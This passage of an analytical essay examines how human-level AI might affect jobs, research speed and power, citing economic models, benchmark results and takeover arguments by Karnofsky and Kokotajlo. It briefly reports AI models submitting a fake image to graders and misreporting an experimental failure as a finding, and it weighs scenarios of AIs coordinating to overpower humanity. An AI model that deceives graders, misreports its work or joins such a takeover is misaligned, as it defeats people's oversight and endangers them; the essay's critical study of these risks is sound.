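Routine workers could keep some of their work only if *η* for AI were greater than 1/*q*², which is 16 in this example. But an AI with *η* above 4 couldn't usefully answer the most distant questions. Because *q* is always below 0.5 in the model, 1/*q*² is always above 4, so any AI good enough to answer every question displaces all the routine workers.

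This result depends on strong assumptions. The manager compares only the value of the answers and ignores what each kind of worker costs, so routine workers can't keep their jobs by being cheaper. The model also assumes that the geniuses' discoveries can't be reused, but in reality a genius who answers a hard question leaves knowledge that others can apply. If the answers at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 were known, routine workers could handle almost every question on the line. Abundant genius might then create work for ordinary people or ordinary machines, a possibility the model rules out.

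In a later essay described by Wladawsky-Berger, Agrawal and Gans ask whether institutions can absorb so much new ability quickly enough. A hospital that makes a thousand brilliant diagnoses a day still needs enough nurses and operating theatres to treat the patients.

### When would people become redundant?

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that the effect of low-priced AI on human workers depends on what becomes scarce and on whether AI can finish a job without a person.

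If there is too little compute for all the problems worth solving, people keep their jobs because each hour of their work saves compute. If there is more than enough compute and AI can work alone, useful problems become scarce. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, so a median-level AGI would put half the workforce out of work. Most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a company with customers or exclusive data.

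If AI is plentiful but each job still needs a person to take responsibility or do something physical, human time becomes the scarce resource. People then receive all the income, and their pay becomes more equal because free AI supplies most of the expertise. Garicano's example is radiology, where scans vary and someone has to be liable for mistakes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but demand for them and their wages have since reached record levels.

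Useful problems need not stay scarce, because entrepreneurs can find more. To turn a vague need into a job for AI, they must specify the problem, supply the data and check the result. Suppose this costs 0.3 for a problem whose solution is worth 1, and the AI solves 80% of such problems. Attempting each new problem is then worth 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.3 it costs, so entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again, and human work keeps its value. If the cost were 0.9, they would stop because it would exceed the expected value.

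Garicano therefore thinks people would lose their economic role, as horses did, only if AI could work alone, there were more compute than problems to use it on, and new problems were too expensive to define. He is right that cheap AI isn't enough to cause this. But a capable AI could also learn to specify jobs and check results, which would lower the cost of creating problems and remove some of the work he expects people to do.

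### More researchers or better ones?

Exceptional ability should matter most in research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a large set of tasks done by either people or machines, and has a laboratory divide its budget optimally among them. He assumes that about a third of spending goes to machines, in line with American and international figures for non-labour costs. He also uses a study of hundreds of scientific fields, which implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can replace another) of about 0.5. That study measured how team members' contributions combine, so its result may not carry over to machines.

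In this model, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the ability of every human researcher, for the same pay, would raise it by only 54%, because the machines would not improve. Doubling the quality of the machines would raise it by 23%. Even infinitely good machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast if people still had to do all the tasks they do now.

Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. The table shows the rate of progress, compared with today's, if machines already do half of all research tasks and then take over some of the rest.

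| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | If AI is as cost-effective as present research machines | If all machines become infinitely good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 225 |

The highest figure is larger than Amdahl's law would suggest because researchers can shift money to the tasks AI hasn't taken over. Once AI does 90% of human tasks, the remaining tasks are ones that used to take up a fifteenth of the budget. Removing everything else makes research 15 times as fast, and spending the whole budget on the remaining tasks speeds them up by another factor of 15. That second gain isn't available if the remaining task is waiting for patients to recover, because more money doesn't shorten the wait.

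Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With these assumptions, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to reach that speed, however capable it was. If it took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as good as they are now. A country of geniuses in a data centre would therefore not transform a field where most tasks require work outside a computer. Robots of ordinary ability that could run the experiments might help more.

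In the model, a machine's quality matters only in relation to its price, so making it 100 times cheaper speeds up research exactly as much as making it 100 times better. Unlimited average researchers would therefore be as good as unlimited geniuses, provided that both could do the same tasks. But if a task requires an insight that an average mind could never have, average machines can't do it, however cheap they are. In Jones's terms, exceptional ability is valuable here because it increases the share of tasks that machines can do.

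The gain should vary greatly between fields. In November 2026, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* combined an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with scenarios for faster research. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, Jones and his co-authors estimate that output in computer science and statistics could rise up to 15-fold if AI did all the non-physical work, but that it would rise only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Wide use of what AI can already do might double output in some fields. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which suggests that bottlenecks are already moving.

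Even very fast research in a few fields would not speed up the whole economy to the same extent. Better software doesn't make houses much cheaper to build, and people spend more of their income on whatever improves slowly. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. But he points out that a much smaller acceleration would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today, instead of about 15 times.

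## What have AI systems that outscore most people changed so far?

Growth models have separate cases for machine workers of ordinary ability and machine experts. But AI might go from ordinary to expert ability so quickly that companies would never reorganise around ordinary machine workers. Current systems already outscore most people on many written tests, so there is some evidence of how much high scores matter outside the tests.

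### How long does AI stay at an ordinary level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines. This would seem to imply that an AI that has caught up with the village idiot will overtake Einstein soon afterwards.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes how long programs took to move through the range of human skill at games. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, which a modest club player might have, to the world champion's 2800. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat a player of almost world-champion strength until 1994. Go took around 25 years. Progress was fastest in the quiz show Jeopardy!, where a program went from the level of weaker champions to beating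 the best in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses that the whole range from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade.

AI Impacts also doubts that people must be close in ability because their brains are similar. Runners' bodies are nearly identical in design too, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so some brains will always work less well than others, however hard the basic design was to evolve. The fact that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse doesn't mean that adding a random part would improve it.

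Recent crossings have been much faster. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people were still mocking the leading models in 2023 because they couldn't reliably multiply large numbers. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal Claude models. This progress took about three and a half years, including the 16 months after the Olympiad.

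AI systems have improved at a similar pace in programming contests. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in online contests. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. Progress at games has sped up too. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in only six months.

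These dates support Yudkowsky's conclusion about speed better than his reason for it. The time AI takes to get from average to world-class depends on how fast developers improve it as well as on the size of the gap. If closing the gap requires 100 times as much computing, it takes 13 years when the computing available doubles every two years, but less than three when it grows fivefold a year. Mathematics and contest programming are also unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check the answers.

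### Has AGI arrived?

In each of these cases, AI passed the ordinary level in a single skill. It does so in different years for different skills, so no system has been average at everything. A system's relative standing can differ even between two technical skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model sets a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematical tests but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index.

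Some industry leaders think AI has already done enough to count as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or named a test.

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found evidence of ability in several relevant areas, but nobody had tested Astra directly in others, and researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra's scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest group of FrontierMath problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also points out that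 a different, more capable OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that the company had just proposed, so the proof isn't necessarily evidence of what Astra can do. A company's models may together be able to do almost anything even if no single model can.

A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. On the unfamiliar problems of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

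Researchers who used the term "AGI" before it was fashionable also disagree. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general but not very good. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, not from the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Matching Goertzel would still be a high standard, since few people could do everything he can.

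In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. This is a higher bar than matching the median person, and he thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly meets it. Given a single instruction, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public documentation and wrote six games for it. It also designed a business that would use the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, partly because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return.

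Fable's weaknesses were mostly in judgement. Mollick asked it for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first attempt was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick complaining, but it didn't catch any of them itself.

### Large changes in mathematics and AI research

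The clearest effects so far are in mathematics. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026, most of them by AI or with its help. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year.

In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result,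 so a mathematician's monthly salary could pay for several.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct application so far for any of the 372 results. One is a faster way to compute a Fourier transform, which engineers do constantly, but the improvement is far too small for anyone to adopt. Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to judge mathematics by its immediate uses, because people often find uses for an idea long after its discovery. He expects that some of these ideas would prove useful if mathematicians understood them, or if AI understood and applied them.

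AI has also changed how AI companies work. According to Anthropic's securities filing, reported by Infobae in October, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

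An engineer who produces 45 times as much code isn't 45 times as productive, because some of the code may be longer than necessary, and people still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish. A better measure is how much sooner people reach the same result. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the research organisation METR randomly assigned researchers one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. They were 1.8 times as fast, on a task that suits AI well because the result can be measured by timing the program.

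### Small changes in the rest of the economy

Most businesses have seen much smaller changes. In an international survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, 78% of executives said their firms used AI. The executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years and estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

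Those gains are far below any threshold for transformative AI. The lowest in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition is a tripling of productivity growth. Where productivity normally grows by 1% a year, tripling that growth would add two percentage points, ten times what the executives reported, though the definition uses total factor productivity rather than labour productivity.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Orrell cites World Bank estimates of 43% in the United States and 23% among registered firms in India. Fortune reported in December 2026 that US Census Bureau figures put the American share at only a quarter. The surveys probably cover different kinds of firms and define "use" differently. Use within firms is often light. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only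 16% used it every day.

AI has had little effect on profits so far. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Orrell reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest American technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. The technology companies also sell AI and computing to everyone else, so their gains don't show that using AI is profitable. Slok also found that productivity had not accelerated across the economy.

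Jobs have changed less than managers expected. A year before McKinsey's latest survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% in the latest survey said it had (Rike and Buchanan, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, 2026). American unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026).

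Hiring shows early signs of change. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used 34.8 million job advertisements to compare American companies that were more and less exposed to AI agents. A company counted as exposed if its share price tended to move with the total amount of work people gave to agents each week. After Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, a tool that lets AI agents write software, advertisements grew 4.7% less over six months at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear effect once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents, so the ability to carry out a series of actions seems to matter more to employers than the ability to answer questions. Because the study only compares companies, it can't show how many jobs the whole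 economy gained or lost.

### Can AI do a whole job?

Most benchmarks use short questions with clear answers, while employers pay for finished work. Three projects have tried to measure that more directly.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, graders judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in slightly under half of cases. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 71%. But the tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, which is more help than most employees get. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect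 the best models to matter most in a few fields such as chip design and biology. Their objection makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but a test of what AI can do for the average business should cover the work that most businesses do.

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has a much stricter standard. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects together represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work and cost over $140,000. An AI agent has to complete each one alone. Human graders then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

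Scores have risen rapidly:

| Date | Best model | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the July figure from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November figure from Anthropic's comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more before it nears the maximum. Hinchcliffe warns that 41.3% is not the share of jobs AI could take, because the index covers only selected remote projects and leaves out the rest of what employees do.

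Some of the progress came from using the models better. 新智元 reports that for the July tests, the developers added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human graders with AI, but the AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model.

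A rising score might not immediately lead to automation, because AI can still cost more than a freelancer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, about a quarter of the average price of $580. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because most attempts failed. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to check the results. So AI may have become cheaper than freelancers at this kind of work only in late 2026, and only where results are easy to check.

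*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and running small experiments, and graded them as it would grade an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Fable 5.2 met 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, though the two models scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in the follow-up met the employee standard on any task.

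Some of the mistakes would have been serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Staff now leave some of that work to AI.

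A model that meets 82% of the requirements has automated less than 82% of the work, because the chances of failure add up across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long job. If a report has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, only 2% of its reports will meet them all. At 95% per requirement, 36% will. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which would make both figures somewhat higher. Progress can therefore look useless to an employer for a long time and then make a large difference within a year or two.

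All three tests compare AI with people who do the work for a living. The median adult could not design a building or animate a film to a client's satisfaction, and would probably complete very few of the 240 freelance projects. Fable 5.2 is far above an ordinary person by this measure. But employers hire specialists for this kind of work. An AI can therefore outscore most people at almost everything and still be less useful to each employer than the specialist who already works there.

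### Why have the economic effects been so small?

Missing skills explain much of the contrast. If they are the main obstacle, AI should have large effects where it can finish the work and small ones where someone has to correct it, which matches the record well. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so AI's mistakes there are easy to find, but most office work has no such test. Hong and colleagues explain their results the same way, since every piece of work that earned 65% would still need a person to find and fix the mistakes. This also explains why few firms report higher profits even though many use AI.

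Imas and colleagues put more weight on weak coordination between agents. If they are right, AI should already do well at jobs that one person can do alone and fail mainly at those that need a team. Mathematics fits this prediction, since most of OpenAI's 372 results needed little computing and no swarm of agents. But the best model still fails at most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which came from individual freelancers. Coordination may become the main obstacle later, once AI can do each part of the work. Tests of separate projects also leave out much of ordinary employment, such as finding out what a colleague actually wants.

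Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected slow effects even from very capable systems. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is usually the slowest stage because people have to learn new habits, companies have to rearrange their work, and regulators have to decide what is safe. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

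If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap between what AI can do and what businesses do with it should persist for years, and the companies that reorganise most thoroughly should benefit first. Anthropic fits this prediction, since its engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. So do the many employees who use AI only a few times a year. But slow adoption can't explain why the models failed Epoch AI's tests, because the testers were trying hard to use them. A broad version of the theory also has trouble explaining why mathematics went from a few major results a year to dozens in six months, although mathematicians may need much longer to understand them.

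AI may also have had larger effects than the statistics show. A proof that nobody sells adds nothing to measured output beyond the cost of producing it. Reorganising a company can make productivity seem to fall at first, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve in 2021. If five of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the firm sells less that year, though it has built something valuable. If this explanation is right, measured productivity should rise later even if AI improves no further, and executives should already see benefits that official statistics miss. Yet most executives report little effect on jobs or profits.

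More importantly, the figures lag behind the models. The executives' survey covered three years, and for most of that time the best model could complete fewer than 3% of the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, so no annual figures reflect its use. The small effects up to 2026 are good evidence about the weaker models that businesses were using, but not about what the newest ones will do.

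Figures for 2027 and 2028 should help distinguish these explanations. If missing skills were the main obstacle, profits and productivity should start to rise soon after the jump from 15.8% to 41.3%, first in the kinds of remote work the index covers. If organisations are the obstacle, most companies will see little change even when AI can complete nearly all of the projects.

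## How much power over other people does intelligence bring?

Human-level AI could also change who controls an economy, but solving problems doesn't always bring control. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) uses his case to distinguish between the power a society gains from intelligent people and the power those people hold themselves, which forecasts about AI often treat as the same thing. Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick, but he had very little power.

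### Solving problems and commanding people

Patel gave a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations, and then noticed that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. They have the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work with them. A president can send an army abroad because soldiers and citizens accept the government as legitimate, and a private citizen couldn't do the same, however well they reasoned.

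Patel accepts that an AI could want power and be good at getting it. But he argues that companies currently make AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as programming, and that skill at those tasks has little to do with power.

The essay *Intelligence as privilege escalation* similarly distinguishes what makes humanity powerful from what makes one person powerful among others. (In computer security, "privilege escalation" means gaining more access to a system than its owner granted.) Individuals compete within markets and governments, and humanity's power over nature is only the background to that contest. But the essay points out that charm and other social skills come from the brain, so they are arguably a kind of intelligence. On this view, a brilliant physicist who could never win an election lacks an ability that a machine might have.

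A reader who replied to Patel stressed that an AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies might pursue the same goal. Patel's argument doesn't rule that out, but a machine with both talents would be far more capable than the median person. It would still need people to obey it, or some way to manage without them.

### How able are the people in charge?

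The disputed finding about top earners came from Sweden's compulsory military test, which also covers the country's business leaders. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army had measured their cognitive ability and height at 18, and psychologists had interviewed them to judge qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the median head of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, with other men.

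| Measure | Share of men who ranked lower |
| --- | --- |
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Psychologists' rating | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income from work | 99.9% |

The combined measure weights each trait by how well it predicted who would run a company. The psychologists' rating has a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%, so an extra centimetre of height counts as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Fewer than a fifth of the heads of large companies were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

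Politicians score at a similar level. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same test and found that male mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above other men in cognitive ability, and male members of parliament 0.84. About one man in five reaches the higher figure. Doctors scored highest of the professions compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but their leadership scores were among the lowest.

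Studies of leadership in general have also found a moderate link with intelligence. *Intelligence and leadership*, a meta-analysis of 151 samples, found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections. The link was stronger when researchers used people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of a written test, so a reputation for intelligence may help a leader more than intelligence itself. University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* describes research by John Antonakis and colleagues suggesting that the best IQ for a leader depends on the group's average IQ, and that people may see a leader whose IQ is far above theirs as less effective.

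These figures give some support to the view that ability brings power. Half the heads of large companies came from the top 5% of men on the combined measure, so a man in that group was 19 times as likely to get such a job as a man outside it. A man in the top 17% on cognitive ability alone was about five times as likely as other men to get one. Family background doesn't fully explain the pattern among politicians, because they also outscored their own brothers, by 70% as much as they outscored the whole population.

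Someone who thinks that position, allies and luck matter more than intelligence can cite the same figures. Only about one in 900 of the men in the top 5% ran a large company. Many of the others didn't want to, but 18,000 of them were managers, more than 100 times the number of large-company heads. The three traits explained only about a tenth of those heads' extra pay. Some men also inherited their position. Company heads who belonged to the owning family scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than heads of companies without a controlling family.

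Both readings are right because far more people have the ability than there are posts to fill. People need that ability to have a realistic chance, but which of them succeed depends on other things. A median-level AGI would be a weak candidate by these standards, and so would each of a million copies of it. If such machines gained power, they would probably do so by some route other than promotion.

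### Could AIs no cleverer than people overpower humanity?

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky's argument is about numbers and resources. The several hundred million AI copies he describes would outnumber the US armed forces and reserves by more than 100 to one, and he expects the AI population to grow until it rivals humanity in size and wealth. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even if none were geniuses.

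Karnofsky doesn't argue in this essay that AIs would want to attack. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win. In a later interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said that the entire case for extreme concern about AI could be made on the assumption that it never becomes smarter than a human. (He also mentioned that he is married to the president of Anthropic.)

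To win, the AIs must be numerous and capable enough, share an aim, and be able to affect the physical world. Governments must also fail to stop them in time, and too few other AIs must side with humanity.

Karnofsky's numbers are plausible, although the computing power used for a present-day training run would support far fewer AI workers than he assumes. His argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require more ability than "no smarter than humans" suggests. His AIs have the skills of unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, and in the interview he describes them as equal to the most capable humans. A hundred million machines of median ability might never produce the new technology that he expects his AIs to develop.

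Karnofsky acknowledges that the shared aim is an assumption. It is more plausible for AIs than for a hundred million people, because copies of one model have had identical training. But identical training doesn't guarantee cooperation. If two rival firms each tell a copy of the same model to win the same contract, the copies are working against each other. So far, AI agents have often cooperated badly on assigned work, but they have also coordinated on things they weren't asked to do.

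The comparison with another planet overstates the AIs' access to the physical world. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, whereas AIs depend on people for chips, buildings and electricity. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to overcome it, partly because companies will by then have put AI in control of many machines for ordinary commercial reasons. How dangerous the AIs are therefore depends heavily on how much physical work people have handed over to them. AIs that ran the power stations and chip factories would need people far less than equally intelligent AIs that only wrote reports.

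Karnofsky expects governments to see some warning signs but doubts that these would be enough. He points out that people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Governments have put down many revolts, and they could in principle shut down data centres. But a shutdown would do more economic damage as the economy came to rely on AI. If AI did half of a country's work, a government that switched it off because of an ambiguous warning might lose half of the country's output, while a rival country kept its own AI running. Governments would lose the least by acting early, when they would also have the least evidence of danger.

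One objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. He replies that a balance of power between AIs is no protection if all of them would join forces against humanity. This is true, but the danger depends heavily on how many would join. Suppose there are eight billion people and ten billion AIs, and each AI counts for as much as one person. If all the AIs turned against people, they would have a narrow majority. If 30% did and the rest sided with people, the attackers would be outnumbered five to one. The attackers would need 90% of the AIs to reach equal numbers, or 54% if there were 100 billion AIs.

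In the interview, Karnofsky describes a good outcome in much the same terms. Dangerous AIs would exist, but safe ones would outnumber them, just as law-abiding people outnumber criminals today. This would only work if people could tell which AIs were dangerous and stop any AI whose developer refused to have it tested.

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether nearly all AIs would share a harmful aim or only a few would have it. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that a fault in the usual training methods could appear in all of them at once. But choosing the same wrong answer in a test doesn't necessarily mean that two models have the same aims. Karnofsky argues convincingly that a united population of billions of AIs that controlled much of industry would be formidable whatever its IQ, but he gives much less reason to expect it to be united.

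He is also less certain than some other researchers about what would follow. He told Wiblin that even if AIs with their own values took over, they might not kill everyone, because letting people live well on Earth could take up a tiny share of the AIs' resources.

### Small groups that conquered large states

Karnofsky says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. Some groups in history have conquered others despite having far fewer people and resources. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such conquests from the early sixteenth century.

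| Leader | Initial or usual force | Opponents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Captured the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Seized the emperor and the capital, though Spain needed until 1572 for full control |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean | Held the main strategic ports by 1513 |

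The conquerors had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain their success. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the conquerors also succeeded through skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

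The conquistadors didn't need to be united. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI with a modest advantage might take over the world without godlike technology.

Critics objected that disease explains much of the conquests' success. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three history books. He points out that Afonso had no epidemic to help him.

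But Afonso took ports, not an empire, and he may have faced less resistance at sea than he would have on land. According to the London Review Bookshop's description of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans gained control of the seas by default because local powers cared mainly about land. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large empire that was free of disease.

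Historians also object that the forces were not small. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a myth that 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztecs. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the empire for decades, supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the land. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up around 1% of the army that attacked the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 of them alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues more generally that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to states that were too strong to fight, cases that a list of famous conquests leaves out.

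The Spaniards' allies weaken Kokotajlo's case less than they seem to, because the Spaniards ended up in charge of them. Carballo explains that the peoples of central Mexico were used to empires that collected taxes and left local politics alone, so they didn't expect Spain to rule directly. Tlaxcala did better than most and remained partly self-governing for the rest of the century. So a newcomer of ordinary ability can gain great power by joining an existing conflict, if its partners misjudge what it will do afterwards. Kokotajlo suggests that something similar might happen in a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers of the winning side.

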